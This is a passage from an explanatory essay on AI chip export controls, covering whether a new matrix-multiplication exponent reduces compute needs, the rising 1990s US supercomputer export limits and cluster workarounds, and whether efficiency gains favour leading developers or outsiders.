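Outsiders would benefit once the methods became known. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas officials could in principle find and seize hidden chips. He argues that halting AI development for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. The NSA tried to restrict cryptographic research around 1980 and had to settle for a voluntary review that changed very little. Barnett thinks restrictions on people would become far less effective once AI systems could do the research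 themselves.

### Does faster matrix multiplication help?

Most of the calculations in AI models are for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes a number of steps proportional to *n*^3. In November 2026, as Andreas Maier reported that month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying very large matrices takes about *n*^2.25 steps even with the best method.

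Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192, so *n* is about 8,000 for many of its matrices. At *n* = 8,192, *n*^3 is 861 times *n*^2.25. But the new method takes *c* × *n*^2.25 steps, where *c* is a constant that the exponent doesn't determine. If *c* is more than 861 times the ordinary method's constant, the new method is slower at this size.

Nobody uses the methods behind the previous record, an exponent of about 2.37, because their constants are so large. If the new method's constant were a million times the ordinary one, it would need fewer operations than the ordinary method only when *n* exceeded 100 million. At that size, a single *n*-by-*n* table with one byte per number would fill 10 million gigabytes.

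A small constant would not guarantee a saving either. AI chips have circuits built for ordinary multiplication, and they use rounded numbers, so a more complicated method could magnify the rounding errors. When a model generates an answer for one user, the chip spends most of its time reading the weights from memory, so doing less arithmetic would hardly help. The result is a major advance in mathematics, but the exponent alone is no reason to expect AI to need fewer chips.

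### What happened to the supercomputer controls

James Lewis's best precedent for the failure of chip controls is the American limit on computer exports in the 1990s. The government measured computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required export licences for those above a limit that depended on the buyer's country.

The government kept raising the limit. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it changed as follows:

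| Date of the change | Computers below this speed needed no licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The American performance limit on computer exports rose 27-fold in six years, including five increases within 30 months, as officials tried to keep up with the computers on the market. In 1999 Apple boasted in advertisements that American export rules treated its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer.

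The controls would have stopped working even if *g* were close to 1. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, *h* is about 1.6, and a tenfold gap closes in five years even if the programs don't improve.

Clusters made the limit even less useful. In 1994 researchers at NASA linked 16 ordinary PC processors with standard network equipment and ran them as one machine, which they called Beowulf. A licence rule that rated each computer separately could not stop a buyer from doing the same. In December 2000 GAO judged the controls on individual machines ineffective. Clusters of mass-produced processors later dominated the list of the world's fastest computers, so special hardware lost its lead in the most demanding computing as well as in older tasks.

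The AI rules avoid part of this mistake, because the November 2026 rule on rented computing counts linked data centres together. Unlike the supercomputer processors of the 1990s, AI chips are already a mass-market product with a huge research budget, so ordinary PC processors are unlikely to overtake them. Officials are more likely to repeat the earlier pattern of raising the limit as older chips become common, as they have already done for the H200. Each increase would give up control of some fixed abilities and keep it only on whatever was newest.

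### Who gains more from better methods?

Falling compute requirements help leading developers as well as outsiders. Pilz and colleagues, whose work on efficiency Scher and Thiergart cite, distinguish an access effect, which lets more people reach a given ability, from a performance effect, which lets those who already have the most compute reach new abilities, usually before anyone else. A company that can train a model with a tenth of the compute it used to need will usually use the rest to train a better one.

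On this view, the largest developers will usually discover a model's dangerous capabilities first, and will have until *T* runs out to fix vulnerable software or warn the government. Chip controls would be worth keeping even if they only lengthened this period, and their value would depend on how defenders used it.

The argument is strongest where defenders can act quickly and their repairs reach everyone, and weaker where an attack has no good defence, because a better model would not help. It also depends on the leading developer sharing its discoveries with the people who need protection, when it may prefer to keep them secret or sell them.

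Repairs can take much longer than the delays that chip controls now provide. American companies were free to drop their weak export ciphers in 2000, and strong replacements already existed, but attackers could still exploit the old ciphers on many websites in 2015.
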